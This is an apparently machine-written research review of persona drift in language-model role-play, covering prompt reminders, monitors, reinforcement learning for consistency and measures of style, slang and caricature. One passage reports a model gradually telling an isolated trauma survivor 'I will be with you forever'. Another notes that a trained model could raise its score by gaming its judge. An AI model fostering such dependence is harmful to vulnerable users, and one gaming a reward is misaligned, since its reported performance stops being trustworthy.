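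Placebo exchanges suggest that the reminder's content may matter less than it seems. Ding and colleagues interpret the effect as a generic reset, in which this kind of interruption returns the model to its default register. The reason hardly matters for a coding assistant, whose developer wants that default, but it would matter a great deal for a simulated bank manager, because a generic reset could make the model drop the role and speak as the assistant. The method therefore needs to be tested on assigned personas before anyone assumes it keeps them in place.

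### Slow fading and early shifts

The four experiments disagree about timing, partly because they tested different voices in different company.

| Study | Voice tested | Other side of the conversation | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Default voice, and personas for two models | Another copy of the model | Stronger in larger models |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Eight fictional characters | Messages fixed in advance | Decline over more than 100 rounds |
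| Venkit and colleagues | 27 companion personas | Synthetic users | Persona loss that varied by model and trait |
| Ding and colleagues | Default assistant | Programmers at work | Often present at the first measurement |

In the session that Ding and colleagues show in detail, the gap averaged 0.72 and was positive at all 12 points, but did not grow steadily. The software compacted the conversation five times, replacing old parts with a summary to save space, but this did not restore the original register. In general, compaction did not reliably remove the drift or make it worse.

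Drift that looks immediate in a session this long could have built up over hundreds of steps. Ding and colleagues measured at tenths of a session and around compactions, so the first measurement in a session of 9,643 steps may have come after about 960 steps. They describe the contexts as about 30,000 characters long, or roughly 5,000 words, which is far less text than such a session would produce. If the models saw about that much at every point, late measurements involved no more text than early ones, and the absence of growth in drift is weak evidence about the effect of length.

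The smooth decline in *Persistent Personas?* is an average over eight characters and seven models, so it may hide sudden losses. *ANIMASK* records each character separately and counts a persona as present if its scores for traits and for relationships are each above a threshold at four of the five interviews. Because the rule allows one bad interview, it can distinguish a lapse from a lasting loss. Venkit and colleagues define drift as "gradual or recurrent", which also covers a companion that repeatedly slips and recovers. Comparing only the first and last answers would miss this pattern.

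### Length and content

When a persona fades over a long conversation, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the conversation's length or its content. Luz de Araujo and colleagues have the best evidence on this for assigned characters. They compared interviews with conversations in which users asked for itineraries and recipes. Both kinds had about the same number of rounds, but the characters faded more in the second, so something about the requests, or about the long, practical answers they invite, must matter. An agent that has written 60 recipes has also added 60 examples of an assistant's work to the conversation. But the characters faded in the interviews too, so either length has its own effect or 100 rounds of interview also contain enough assistant-like text to weaken a character.

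*AI YOU Town* (2026) reused the eight characters and the 100-round format, and compared a single persona prompt at the start with periodic updates from a stored memory of the persona. The updates raised style by 0.91 points and knowledge by 0.85, the largest gains of any measure. This fits the attention theory, since the updates put the persona description closer to the next answer. But each update also adds new text about the character, so it changes the content of the conversation as well as the distance.

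ContextEcho tests this more directly with a filler control. The filler is as long as the real session, so length alone cannot produce the gap. Shuffled text from the real session and text from unrelated sessions shifted the register by similar amounts, so the cause seems to be this general type of working material rather than the history of a particular project. However, length may still have an effect, because the gap includes only the change beyond what the filler causes. If 5,000 words of nonsense also made a model less assistant-like than it is in a fresh chat, the formula would subtract that change.

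*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a long-running agent whose failures depended on whether its persona prompt was present, not on whether it had gone through one repeated exchange or 15.

Ding and colleagues' result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding. Lu and colleagues measured the models while they answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask something personal. A model could write code just as the assistant would and still name Python as its favourite when asked. Ding and colleagues also kept the last message the same in both contexts, so the gap must come from what preceded it. Lu and colleagues had found that the latest message largely determines where a model stands on the Assistant Axis, and the two results together suggest that the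 earlier conversation shapes how a model responds to that message.

The model changed more slowly in Lu and colleagues' most serious case. A user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience confided in Qwen and withdrew further from other people, and the model gradually went from sympathizing to saying "I will be with you forever". The content became more extreme as the conversation got longer, so this case cannot show whether the content or the length caused the change.

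The filler control has not been tried with an assigned persona. Researchers could give a model the bank manager's description, followed by a real interview, an equally long stretch of filler or an equally long series of requests for recipes. They could then ask about his pension in a copy of each context. If the model lost the manager's formality after the recipes but kept it after the filler, the content of the requests, rather than their length, would be the cause.

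### Slang and stray content

None of the four experiments counted slang. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by topic, which stays the same whether a speaker says "difficulty" or "bummer". The style rating in *Persistent Personas?* is closer to a measure of slang, since a competent judge should mark Queen Catherine down for saying "no cap". But the judge should also mark her down for using bullet points, and the models became more like their baselines as the scores fell, so the assistant's usual style is a more likely reason for the decline than slang. Venkit and colleagues include style among the things a companion can lose, but they measured it with questionnaires and judgments rather than by counting informal words.

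Ding and colleagues' six features would barely detect slang. Neither "Not gonna lie, two per cent is kinda mid" nor the bank manager's formal answer contains a dash, a paragraph break or any of the hedging or expressive phrases the paper gives as examples, so the program would measure only a difference in length. The change of register that Ding and colleagues describe is mainly a change in how readily the model claims to have tastes and experiences of its own.

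The experiments provide little evidence about off-topic content either. The subject changes often, but the researchers introduce the changes, and a model that gives a shortbread recipe when asked for one is not going off topic. The closest to a direct measurement is a test by Ding and colleagues, in which the user asks for a single command and a program detects any text that the user had ruled out. Such text is usually an introduction to the command or an explanation of it, which is unwanted but on topic, and the test does not separate it from off-topic text such as a stray sentence about preheating the oven.

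## Trials of ways to keep a speaker in character

The simplest way to counter persona drift is to repeat the persona. *AI YOU Town* found that periodic updates improved the style of fictional characters, but did not compare different kinds of update. Activation capping requires access to a model's internal states, and Ding and colleagues tested their inserted exchange on default assistants, not on assigned roles. Most people who run simulations can only choose what to write in the prompt and when. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues published an experiment that compared several such prompting methods.

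### Reminders for a simulated student

Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The high-intensity and moderate versions of the persona differed only in words of frequency, such as whether the student "frequently" or "sometimes" struggles to pay attention. DeepSeek also played the friend, a sympathetic listener who asks short, open questions. Leins and colleagues ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, version and condition, 1,200 in total. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 per speaker.

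The trial had six conditions. In the control condition, the student received no corrections. In four others, the student received either the full persona prompt again or a two-sentence reminder to keep reflecting the persona, either on a fixed schedule or only after drifting. In the sixth, a separate model wrote an instruction about the particular behaviour that had changed.

After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest lines on 18 symptoms from a standard questionnaire for observers of adults with ADHD. Each symptom gets 0 to 3 points, so the total runs from 0 to 54, and Leins and colleagues averaged the four totals. The models saw only those four turns, not the persona prompt, so they could not give credit for symptoms that appeared only in the prompt.

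One program collected these ratings and another sent the corrections, so the control students could be rated in exactly the same way as the others. The student's model received each correction for a single reply, and the correction never entered the transcript, so the judges could not see which students had received one.

| Correction | Timing | First score | Last score | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
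| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares how fast the scores fell after the second rating, because no correction could take effect before then. The control students lost 2.39 points per rating. Repeating the whole persona on a fixed schedule slowed the loss by 35%, to 1.56 points. But every group's scores had already fallen between the first two ratings. Over the whole conversation, the students with behaviour-specific instructions lost an average of 7.7 points, compared with 19.9 for the control students, so the instructions reduced the total loss by about 61%, not 87%.

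The judges agreed closely with one another, but they were the same four models that played the student, and no humans checked their ratings. The trial also had no real students for comparison. Part of the decline could be natural, because someone who has already described losing a worksheet and daydreaming through a lecture may have fewer symptoms left to mention by the end of a chat.

Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder when Leins and colleagues pooled the two versions of the student, but the difference was not significant in either version alone. The short reminder had no significant effect on the moderate student, so it may also do little for personas like the retired bank manager, whose reserve is also a matter of degree. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), an earlier study from the same group, suggested that partial, borderline profiles are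 the hardest to keep stable. It also found that a more structured conversation made behaviour steadier, and adding structure would be easy to try in an interview.

### Waiting for drift

The fixed corrections came after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. The drift-triggered corrections could come after any rating from the second to the sixth, whenever a student's score differed from that student's first score by about 4.3 points or more. This threshold was the typical spread of first scores among control students who shared a model and a version.

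Drift-triggered timing had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, which can act before the student drifts. The students also crossed the drift threshold so often that the system was hardly selective. It sent the whole persona a median of four times and the short reminder five times, compared with three times on the fixed schedule. A different threshold might do better, and Leins and colleagues limit their conclusion to the one they tested.

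The corrections also wore off quickly. When they repeated the whole persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings with a correction in between, and fell by an average of 5.2 points between ratings without one. The second figure includes the steep fall at the start. This pattern probably explains why corrections triggered by drift did better than scheduled ones at the fourth and sixth ratings, which had no scheduled correction just before them.

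The final fixed correction came just before the final rating, which makes the last scores in the table look better than the stretches before them. In a separate run, Leins and colleagues sent the whole persona after every rating from the second to the sixth. The last score was almost the same as with three corrections (13.6 against 13.2), but the sixth was 4.6 points higher. More frequent corrections may therefore keep a persona steadier without much changing its final score.

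### Why the 87% result is exploratory

DeepSeek, acting as a monitor, wrote the behaviour-specific instructions. It read the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing the student's current rating on each symptom with the first one, then wrote two to four sentences on what the student should show more or less of in the current situation.

This condition differs from the others in several ways at once. An extra model uses detailed ratings to write advice for the student about the latest messages. Leins and colleagues did not test these features separately or try giving such instructions on a fixed schedule, so they call the comparison exploratory.

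A more serious problem is that the monitor saw ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the judges would score next. The simulated student may therefore have become better at showing those symptoms without becoming a more convincing person with ADHD. In this condition, separate programs handled measurement and correction, but the correction program received the measurement results directly.

The target was also the student's first rating rather than the persona prompt. Leins and colleagues write that "stability is not validity", and a monitor with this target would help to preserve a portrayal that was bad from the start.

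### Two corrections for the bank manager

Suppose the simulated bank manager has just called his two per cent rise "kinda mid, no cap". A generic correction might be:

> "Remember the person described at the start of this conversation. Continue in a way that naturally reflects his character."

A behaviour-specific one might be:

> "Your last answer used slang ('kinda mid', 'no cap') that this man would not use. Keep his doubts about the two per cent, but express them in plain, formal English. Do not apologise or mention the change."

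The generic correction does not identify the fault, so the model has to infer it. If the model has come to treat the casual voice as the manager's own, the correction may have no effect. But it applies to any fault, including a stray recipe or an offer to explain how fixed increases work.

The specific correction would probably remove the slang from the next answer and keep the opinion, but it would not prevent off-topic content such as a recipe. It also adds two more pieces of slang to the context, and a model that overapplies it might turn the speaker into a caricature who begins every sentence with "I shall".

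Neither correction removes the original slip, which still counts as evidence of a casual speaker. If the correction disappears after one reply, as it did for the simulated students, the transcript still contains "no cap" without the correction. Deleting or rewriting the faulty answer would solve this, but it would also alter the record of the interview.

A monitor also has to detect the slang. A questionnaire about symptoms or opinions would miss it, but the personas of Konnelly and colleagues specify rates of features such as hedging and jargon, which a monitor could compare with the agent's speech. The target should come from the persona prompt. If it came from the opening answers, a manager who used slang in them would be corrected back to slang.

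### Training a model to be consistent

Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to stay in its role. One of their concerns was that simulated patients with depression tend to be "cured" and become cheerful after a few turns.

They defined three measures, all of which use a model judge. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x, and 0 if it does not. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's lines, r₁ to r_T, that fit the persona prompt P:

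(1/T) Σ J(P, r_t)

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that conflict with none of the speaker's earlier lines:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t)

The minimum covers every earlier line r_i, so one conflict is enough to fail a line. The third measure, Q&A consistency, uses five multiple-choice questions about the persona, which the model answers in character after each line:

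(1/(5T)) Σ Σ J(a_k, â_tk)

Here a_k is the correct answer to question k according to the persona prompt, and â_tk is the model's answer after line t. The model sees its persona prompt again when it answers, so it could do well even if its lines in the conversation no longer followed the prompt.

The first two measures can disagree completely. If the model plays the bank manager as a retired ship's cook in all four answers, it scores 0 on prompt-to-line consistency but 1 on line-to-line consistency. If it plays a banker in the first answer and a cook in the other three, its prompt-to-line score rises to 0.25, while its line-to-line score falls to 0 because each later answer conflicts with the first. Line-to-line consistency can detect a clear change of identity, but not an identity that was wrong from the start.

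None of the three measures is designed to detect slang. For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge is instructed to consider the intention behind a line, and "kinda mid" has much the same intention as "barely adequate".

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The judge scored each line the model wrote, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring lines more likely. The table gives prompt-to-line scores before training, after supervised training (in which the model only learned to predict lines from existing dialogues), and after reinforcement learning.

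| Role | Before | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

The paper says that its method reduces inconsistency by over 55%, but its scores imply a larger reduction. The share of inconsistent lines fell by 95% for the chat partner (from 38.1% to 1.9%), 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. The published figure may instead refer to the chat partner's consistency score, which rose by 58.5%, from 0.619 to 0.981. Reinforcement learning added little to what supervised training had achieved for the chat partner, but it was much better for the other two roles.

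Some of the original inconsistency may have been the judge's error. In one printed conversation, a student who likes to connect ideas across subjects links Zeus to Greek tragedy, fate and justice. According to the judge's explanations, all five of the student's lines fit this way of learning, but the judge still marks three of them as contradictions, so the student scores 0.4. A model trained on such verdicts could improve its score partly by avoiding lines that the judge tends to mislabel. The scores reported after training also use the same measure that the training rewarded.

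### Consistently wrong

A measure of line-to-line consistency can miss contradictions of the persona prompt. In ordinary chat, the untrained Llama scored 0.992 on this measure, although about 38% of its lines contradicted the prompt.

In one example, the prompt describes Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery there. In his first line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. He later describes rescuing a hiker from a cliff and his years at a rescue charity. His false history is mostly consistent, so comparing his lines with each other would reveal few contradictions.

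Even the prompt-to-line score of 0.6 is too high. The judge reads each line without the rest of the conversation, so it accepted Ethan's line about joining "the non-profit", which sounds plausible for an environmentalist. The mistake is clear only from the earlier lines, which show that he means a job he never had.

Another persona, Deborah, lives in West Virginia. When her partner praises the parks around Duluth, Minnesota, Deborah repeats the sentence three times, almost word for word, as if she lived there. Echoing like this reliably earns a high line-to-line score, because identical sentences never contradict each other.

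Abdulhai and colleagues report that in longer conversations, prompt-to-line consistency fell for two of their models while line-to-line consistency rose. They suggest that the lines that departed from the prompt agreed with one another. The trend varied by role: between conversations of 10 and 60 lines, the untrained Llama's prompt-to-line score fell from 0.738 to 0.571 when it played patients, but rose from 0.488 to 0.714 in ordinary chat. A speaker can therefore be consistent from line to line while departing far from its prompt, whether or not that departure grows with length.

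*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) makes a related criticism of checks that compare a speaker only with itself. These checks can confirm a stable name, job and set of facts, but they can't confirm the preferences that determine how someone reacts.

### Changing who said what

SPASM, by Luo and Laban, changes the transcript that each agent reads without changing the model's weights. To build a persona, it randomly draws an age, a job, a city, a current concern, an emotion and several traits, including a style of politeness (formal, neutral, casual or blunt). One model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension. Another turns each remaining combination into a short description.

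The instructions for this description are to leave out speaking style. In the published pseudocode, the model playing the client receives only the description, although it is also instructed to match the persona's formality. If the software works the same way, the model isn't given the information that a client is supposed to be formal.

SPASM stores each line of the conversation with its speaker's name. Before an agent replies, SPASM relabels the lines as "self" or "partner" from that agent's point of view. The words and their order stay the same.

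Luo and Laban compared relabelled transcripts with ordinary ones, using three conversations of at most 20 lines for each of 50 personas. With ordinary transcripts, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which of three models played each side. The highest rate came from two copies of GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. With relabelled transcripts, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings.

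A model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, and the annotators apparently considered all of these false alarms. The paper's main text says the annotators read every relabelled conversation, but a note beside the results says they checked the ones the judge had flagged. If the note is right, they could have missed some echoing, though a fall from 82% to zero is hard to explain that way.

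The effect on drift was smaller. Luo and Laban asked the client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation, first before the conversation and then at several points during it. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

Drift is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and can be at most 2. Relabelling reduced it by 0.006 to 0.042. The clearest improvement was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about coping with stress, at 0.75 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's answers about motivation did not detectably change.

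The questions are meant to detect changes in meaning rather than wording. A bank manager who says he values "prudence" before the interview and "playing it safe, no cap" later would probably show little drift. SPASM is a well-supported way to stop two agents from swapping roles, but its effect on slang is therefore unknown.

### Consistent or lifelike?

An agent can get a high consistency score by repeating its persona brief. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes a model judge that gave full marks for persona to an answer crammed with a character's typical expressions, even though it also contained unrelated material. Across the whole test, the system that produced this answer averaged 4.9 for persona, while the paper's own system averaged 3.1. Human raters, however, clearly preferred the paper's own system on at least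 one of their questions. *EduPersona* (2025) tries to keep judges from rewarding caricature by instructing them that consistency does not require repetition and that formulaic expressions should lose points.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. Abdulhai and colleagues used another model judge to rate conversations after training. The patients scored 65% for the quality of their persona but only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. These scores might mean that the patients were rigid, but the paper gives no ratings from before training, so training may not be the cause. They acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of tone. A patient who gradually feels better after good advice could lose points.

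In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people and eight groups of simulated people 50 questions each. They checked the answers for contradictions, compared claims about the world with web searches, and repeated the opening questions at the end. No simulated group matched the real people overall, and the two groups that used models trained for personas, including the model from Abdulhai and colleagues, came last. However, five of the other six groups ran on the newer Gemini 3 Flash, so the training may not be why they came last.

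Kim and colleagues lower the score of a speaker who avoids questions, since someone who says nothing can never contradict himself. They measure internal consistency as the harmonic mean of the share of questions answered properly and the share of answers without a contradiction. A speaker who answers half the questions and never contradicts himself gets 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. This prevents empty answers from scoring well, but it also penalises a bank manager whose prompt requires him to volunteer little. The test does not measure speaking style.

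Lifelike speech also includes small imperfections that don't raise any of these consistency scores. *TRACER* (2026) analysed why simulated users fail to pass as human, and found that they often lack the typos, fillers and unfinished sentences of real users. When the Gemini and Doubao models it tested failed to pass, giving too much information at once was one of the reasons in 78% to 87% of cases.

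A better target might be the amount of consistency that people show. *Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sets of simulated conversations with real ones between people who had each received a short persona. A simulator loses points if its speakers' styles are either less or more recognisable than those of people. A separate naturalness score covers how turns follow one another and how often speakers contradict themselves or their persona.

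Qwen3 14B came closest to people in consistency of style but ranked ninth out of ten for naturalness. Across all ten sets, those closer to people in consistency of style tended to rank lower for naturalness (rank correlation −0.61). Consistency of style was clearly a poor guide to natural conversation here, but ten sets are too few to establish a general trade-off, and a simulator that is close to people in style is not necessarily repetitive. The speakers played by Qwen3 1.7B, one of the smaller models, were easier to recognise by their style than real people were, and Bao and colleagues deducted points for this.

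## Measuring style by counting words and comparing texts

Most consistency scores are based on what a speaker means, so a bank manager who calls his pension rise "kinda mid" can pass. Counting words detects such slips more directly. A program can do it without a model judge and get the same result every time, but someone must first decide how much slang the persona should use. In an experiment Konnelly and colleagues published in October 2026, the persona itself included that information.

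### Personas written as rates

Konnelly and colleagues wrote two versions of each of eight customer personas. The first describes the customer in the usual way, with adjectives, motives and sample phrases. The second sets a level (none, low, medium or high) for eight features: questions, message length, hedges, polite phrases, fillers such as "um", words in capitals, internet abbreviations and emotional tone. A sociolinguist chose the levels by hand. The second version also lists things the customer must and must not do, partly to suppress the assistant voice.

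Each customer went through five scenarios with each of five customer-service agents. Programs then counted the features in the customers' lines, using simple rules for questions and capitals, short word lists for hedges and abbreviations, and a dictionary of emotional words for tone.

To check whether the customers followed their targets, Konnelly and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Suppose four personas have slang targets of none, low, medium and high, and a program finds 0, 2, 1 and 6 slang words per thousand. The four personas form six pairs. In five of them, the persona with the higher target also uses more slang, but the low and medium personas are the wrong way round. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total:

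(5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A perfect match scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. With eight customers and four levels, some customers share a target, so Konnelly and colleagues used tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties.

Tau measures only the order of the rates, so rates of 1, 2, 3 and 6 would score a perfect 1 even though the persona who should never use slang uses some. For a bank manager who should use no slang, the plain count is therefore more informative.

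The other measure is how easily the customers can be told apart, regardless of their targets. A program breaks each customer's side of a conversation into sequences of two to four characters, gives more weight to sequences that few conversations contain, and calculates how similar any two conversations are. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more similar than two by different personas. For example, if two same-persona pairs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and two different-persona pairs have similarities of 0.7 and 0.4, the same-persona similarity is higher in three of the four comparisons (all except 0.6 with 0.7), so the AUC is 0.75.

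AUC can be high even when the voices are wrong. If the bank manager and his grandson swapped voices in every conversation, they would be just as easy to tell apart, and only tau would show the mistake.

### Results by model

The table gives both measures for customers that the prompt described and for customers with target rates. Gemini 3.5 Flash appears twice because Konnelly and colleagues ran it at two levels of reasoning effort.

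| Model | AUC, described | AUC, rates | Tau, described | Tau, rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.483 | 0.593 | 0.194 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.153 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o (voice) | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.255 | 0.489 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.315 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.517 | 0.612 | 0.368 | 0.521 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low | 0.408 | 0.423 | −0.042 | −0.032 |
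| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.481 | 0.482 | −0.041 | 0.014 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403 | 0.426 | −0.089 | −0.065 |

Target rates helped all the OpenAI and Claude models but made almost no difference to Google's. The developer mattered more than the model's general ability. For example, Haiku, the least capable of the three Claude models, gained more in AUC than Opus did, though less in tau.

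The largest change was in internet abbreviations. With target rates, GPT-5-mini's tau for them rose from 0 to 0.838, and the Claude models scored between 0.56 and 0.63. The Google models scored exactly 0 for both abbreviations and fillers in both versions, probably because their customers never used any. GPT-5-mini's tau for politeness rose only from 0.602 to 0.737, since the assistant voice is already polite.

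Several scores are below 0.5, the value Konnelly and colleagues treat as chance. They expected the effect of the conversations' subject to cancel out because all the personas had the same scenarios. But each persona went through a scenario only once per agent, so two conversations by the same persona never concern the same problem, while one in five pairs from different personas do. If pairs with a shared problem were always the most similar and the persona made no difference, the AUC would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, which is close to most of the Google scores. The comparison between the two versions is still fair because both used the same scenarios.

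A further test with GPT-5-mini separated the effect of the rates from that of the list of rules. The AUC was 0.453 for described customers, 0.518 with rates alone and 0.652 with rates and rules, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the rules. Tau was 0.181, 0.489 and 0.619 in the same conditions, with most of the improvement coming from the rates. Giving a rate for each feature was enough to put the customers roughly in the right order, but they became clearly distinct only when the prompt also had rules against sounding like an assistant.

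Two customers, the Tech-Savvy Expert and the Busy Multitasker, remained hard to recognise with every model. Konnelly and colleagues attribute this to their personas, which are defined mostly by the markers they lack. The retired bank manager has the same problem because he is reserved and uses no slang. Even if he were perfectly in character, his messages could contain little for this measure to detect.

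### Faithful but formulaic

Konnelly and colleagues warn that text can match the target rates without sounding natural. Some customers met their targets by starting sentences with a predictable "um" or by repeating "Thank you so much!" and "I hope that's okay!" The program counts each repeated "um" the same as the first.

In a small check, two annotators compared ten pairs of transcripts per model without knowing which version was which. They usually preferred the customers with target rates for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. For Gemini 3.5 Flash at low effort, they had no preference in 85% of cases, which fits its scores. However, they leaned towards the described version of the Frustrated Complainer, while the measures slightly favoured the version with target rates.

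*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) also replaced descriptions of style with separate settings for features such as capitals, punctuation, emoji, typos and abbreviations. Models rewrote existing messages to chatbots in the voices of invented people, keeping the request the same. The rewrites almost always followed the emoji setting but followed the punctuation and capitals settings less reliably. Messages grew longer for personas who write at length but hardly shrank for those who write briefly, so a terse persona may be harder to produce than one who likes emoji.

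Doan and colleagues also had to stop the models from overdoing the style. Applying quirks and colloquialisms in only a quarter of messages had no consistent effect. Telling the model to use at most two chat markers per message, such as greetings, emoji, slang or repeated punctuation, worked better. A cap like this limits the slang in each message, but the model can still use the same "um" in every message.

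### Slang by people and by models

A slang counter depends on its word list, and models do not produce slang the way people do. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) had GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model produce slang terms with definitions and example sentences, then compared these with 9,115 user-contributed entries from the Online Slang Dictionary.

The human entries were split fairly evenly between new words and existing words with new meanings. The models coined new words far more often than they reused existing ones, although the imbalance was smaller when Wu and Sun gave them definitions of real slang. GPT-4o's coinages were more elaborate than people's, with an average of 2.6 meaningful parts per word when it chose its own meanings, compared with 2.0 for people. Llama's averaged only 1.7. When the models reused an existing word, the new meaning was on average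 further from the old one than in human slang, and the distance varied less.

The subjects differed too. Sex, money and swearing were prominent in the human definitions, while typical words in GPT-4o's included "excitement", "playful" and "laughter". Wu and Sun suggest that post-training steers models away from offensive subjects. If so, a simulated angry customer could use slang at the right rate and still sound too cheerful.

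These results cover invented slang rather than slang that slips into a role. Wu and Sun asked for novel usages, which may have encouraged coinage, and a dictionary records what people find worth submitting rather than how often they say it. Both models are old. The preference for coinage still suggests a practical problem, because a word list cannot contain a term a model has just made up.

A model can also combine real slang words in a way that no one would. In *Not that kind of code switching*, Snyder asked ChatGPT to speak as a 16-year-old girl, and the persona worried that her mother would "pull up with a folding chair and vibes". Snyder tried 30 personas and found those closest to Snyder's own life the most convincing, perhaps because the chatbot had adapted to its user. One of the better ones was a human resources director, whose manner may already be close to the assistant voice. We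 cannot tell from one person's impressions which explanation is right.

### Register in grammar

Slang is only the most visible part of register. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 set of 67 grammar and vocabulary features, such as past-tense verbs and nouns made from verbs ("decision" from "decide"). Seven open instruction-tuned models wrote texts in five registers: conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, short stories and news. The prompts described the situation, but in the main experiment they contained no human text to imitate.

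Each text becomes a list of 67 frequencies. To compare 600 human texts with 600 from a model, Nieth and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It combines three averages:

MMD² = similarity among human texts + similarity among model texts − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If the averages were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the result would be 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the model wrote exactly as people do, all three averages would be equal and the result would be 0. The measure also detects a model that matches human writing on average but writes the same kind of text every time, because its texts would be too similar to each other.

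Two random samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register, especially in conversation. There, the models' language was less "involved", Biber's term for speech that focuses more on the interaction than on conveying information. The models also used more constructions like "the man to whom I spoke", which few people say aloud. In nearly every register, they used longer words and more nouns made from verbs than people did.

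This supports teachers' and caregivers' complaints that simulated speakers sound too polished. It also suggests that the faults are easier to notice in some personas than others. For example, "the man to whom I spoke" would suit the bank manager but not his grandson, even if neither uses slang.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a similar difference between simulated and real customers. The simulated customers were more polite, hedged more and did more to save face, while the real customers' vocabulary centred on logistics and problems after a purchase.

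Nieth and colleagues found that no model was closest to people in every kind of text. Qwen models were closest in conversation, stories and news, and a Swiss model, Apertus 70B, was closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Larger models were not reliably better. Including up to three human texts in the prompt usually helped only a little, and in conversation one small Llama model did better with one example than with two or three.

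The comparison is between groups of texts, so it cannot show whether a particular answer suits its speaker. A simulated population could have the right overall distribution of styles even if its older and younger speakers had swapped styles.

### Measuring caricature

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues proposed one of the first ways to measure caricature. To test how GPT-4 plays a retired man discussing online banking, for example, a researcher would collect 100 answers to each of three prompts. The first asks GPT-4 to play the retired man discussing online banking, the second to play "a person" discussing the same topic, and the third to play the retired man with no topic given. As with MAUVE, a separate model converts every answer into numbers that represent its meaning.

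A classifier then tries to tell the retired man's answers about banking from those of "a person". If it can't, the portrayal has no distinguishing features to exaggerate and there is no caricature. If it can, the next step is to find the words that distinguish the answers about banking from the retired man's answers with no topic. These words define a line from the topic to the persona, and each set of answers has an average position on it:

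exaggeration = (tested answers − "a person" answers) / (no-topic answers − "a person" answers)

If "a person" is at −0.3, the retired man with no topic is at 0.5 and his answers about banking are at 0.1, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. This means his answers are halfway between discussing online banking and discussing being a retired man.

In simulated forum comments, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In interviews, the 80-year-old persona also had one of the five highest scores. General, uncontroversial topics such as health led to more caricature than specific ones. When Cheng and colleagues made the health topic more specific in five steps, the score fell. An interviewer who asks about a fixed two per cent rise may therefore get less caricature than one who asks about money in general.

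A low score does not rule out stereotypes. GPT-4's comments as "a woman" scored low, but Cheng and colleagues still found stereotypes in them, such as praise for a new vacuum cleaner when no topic was set. The method also relies on representations of meaning, so it might miss a repeated phrase, such as a bank manager beginning every sentence with "I shall".

### When more context makes a caricature

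Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, looked for exaggeration in wording by comparing models' replies with those of the real people they imitated. They chose 1,186 users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election on X, and had six models reply to the same posts as those users. They gave the models either the user's political leaning alone or the user's name, profile and 30 earlier posts.

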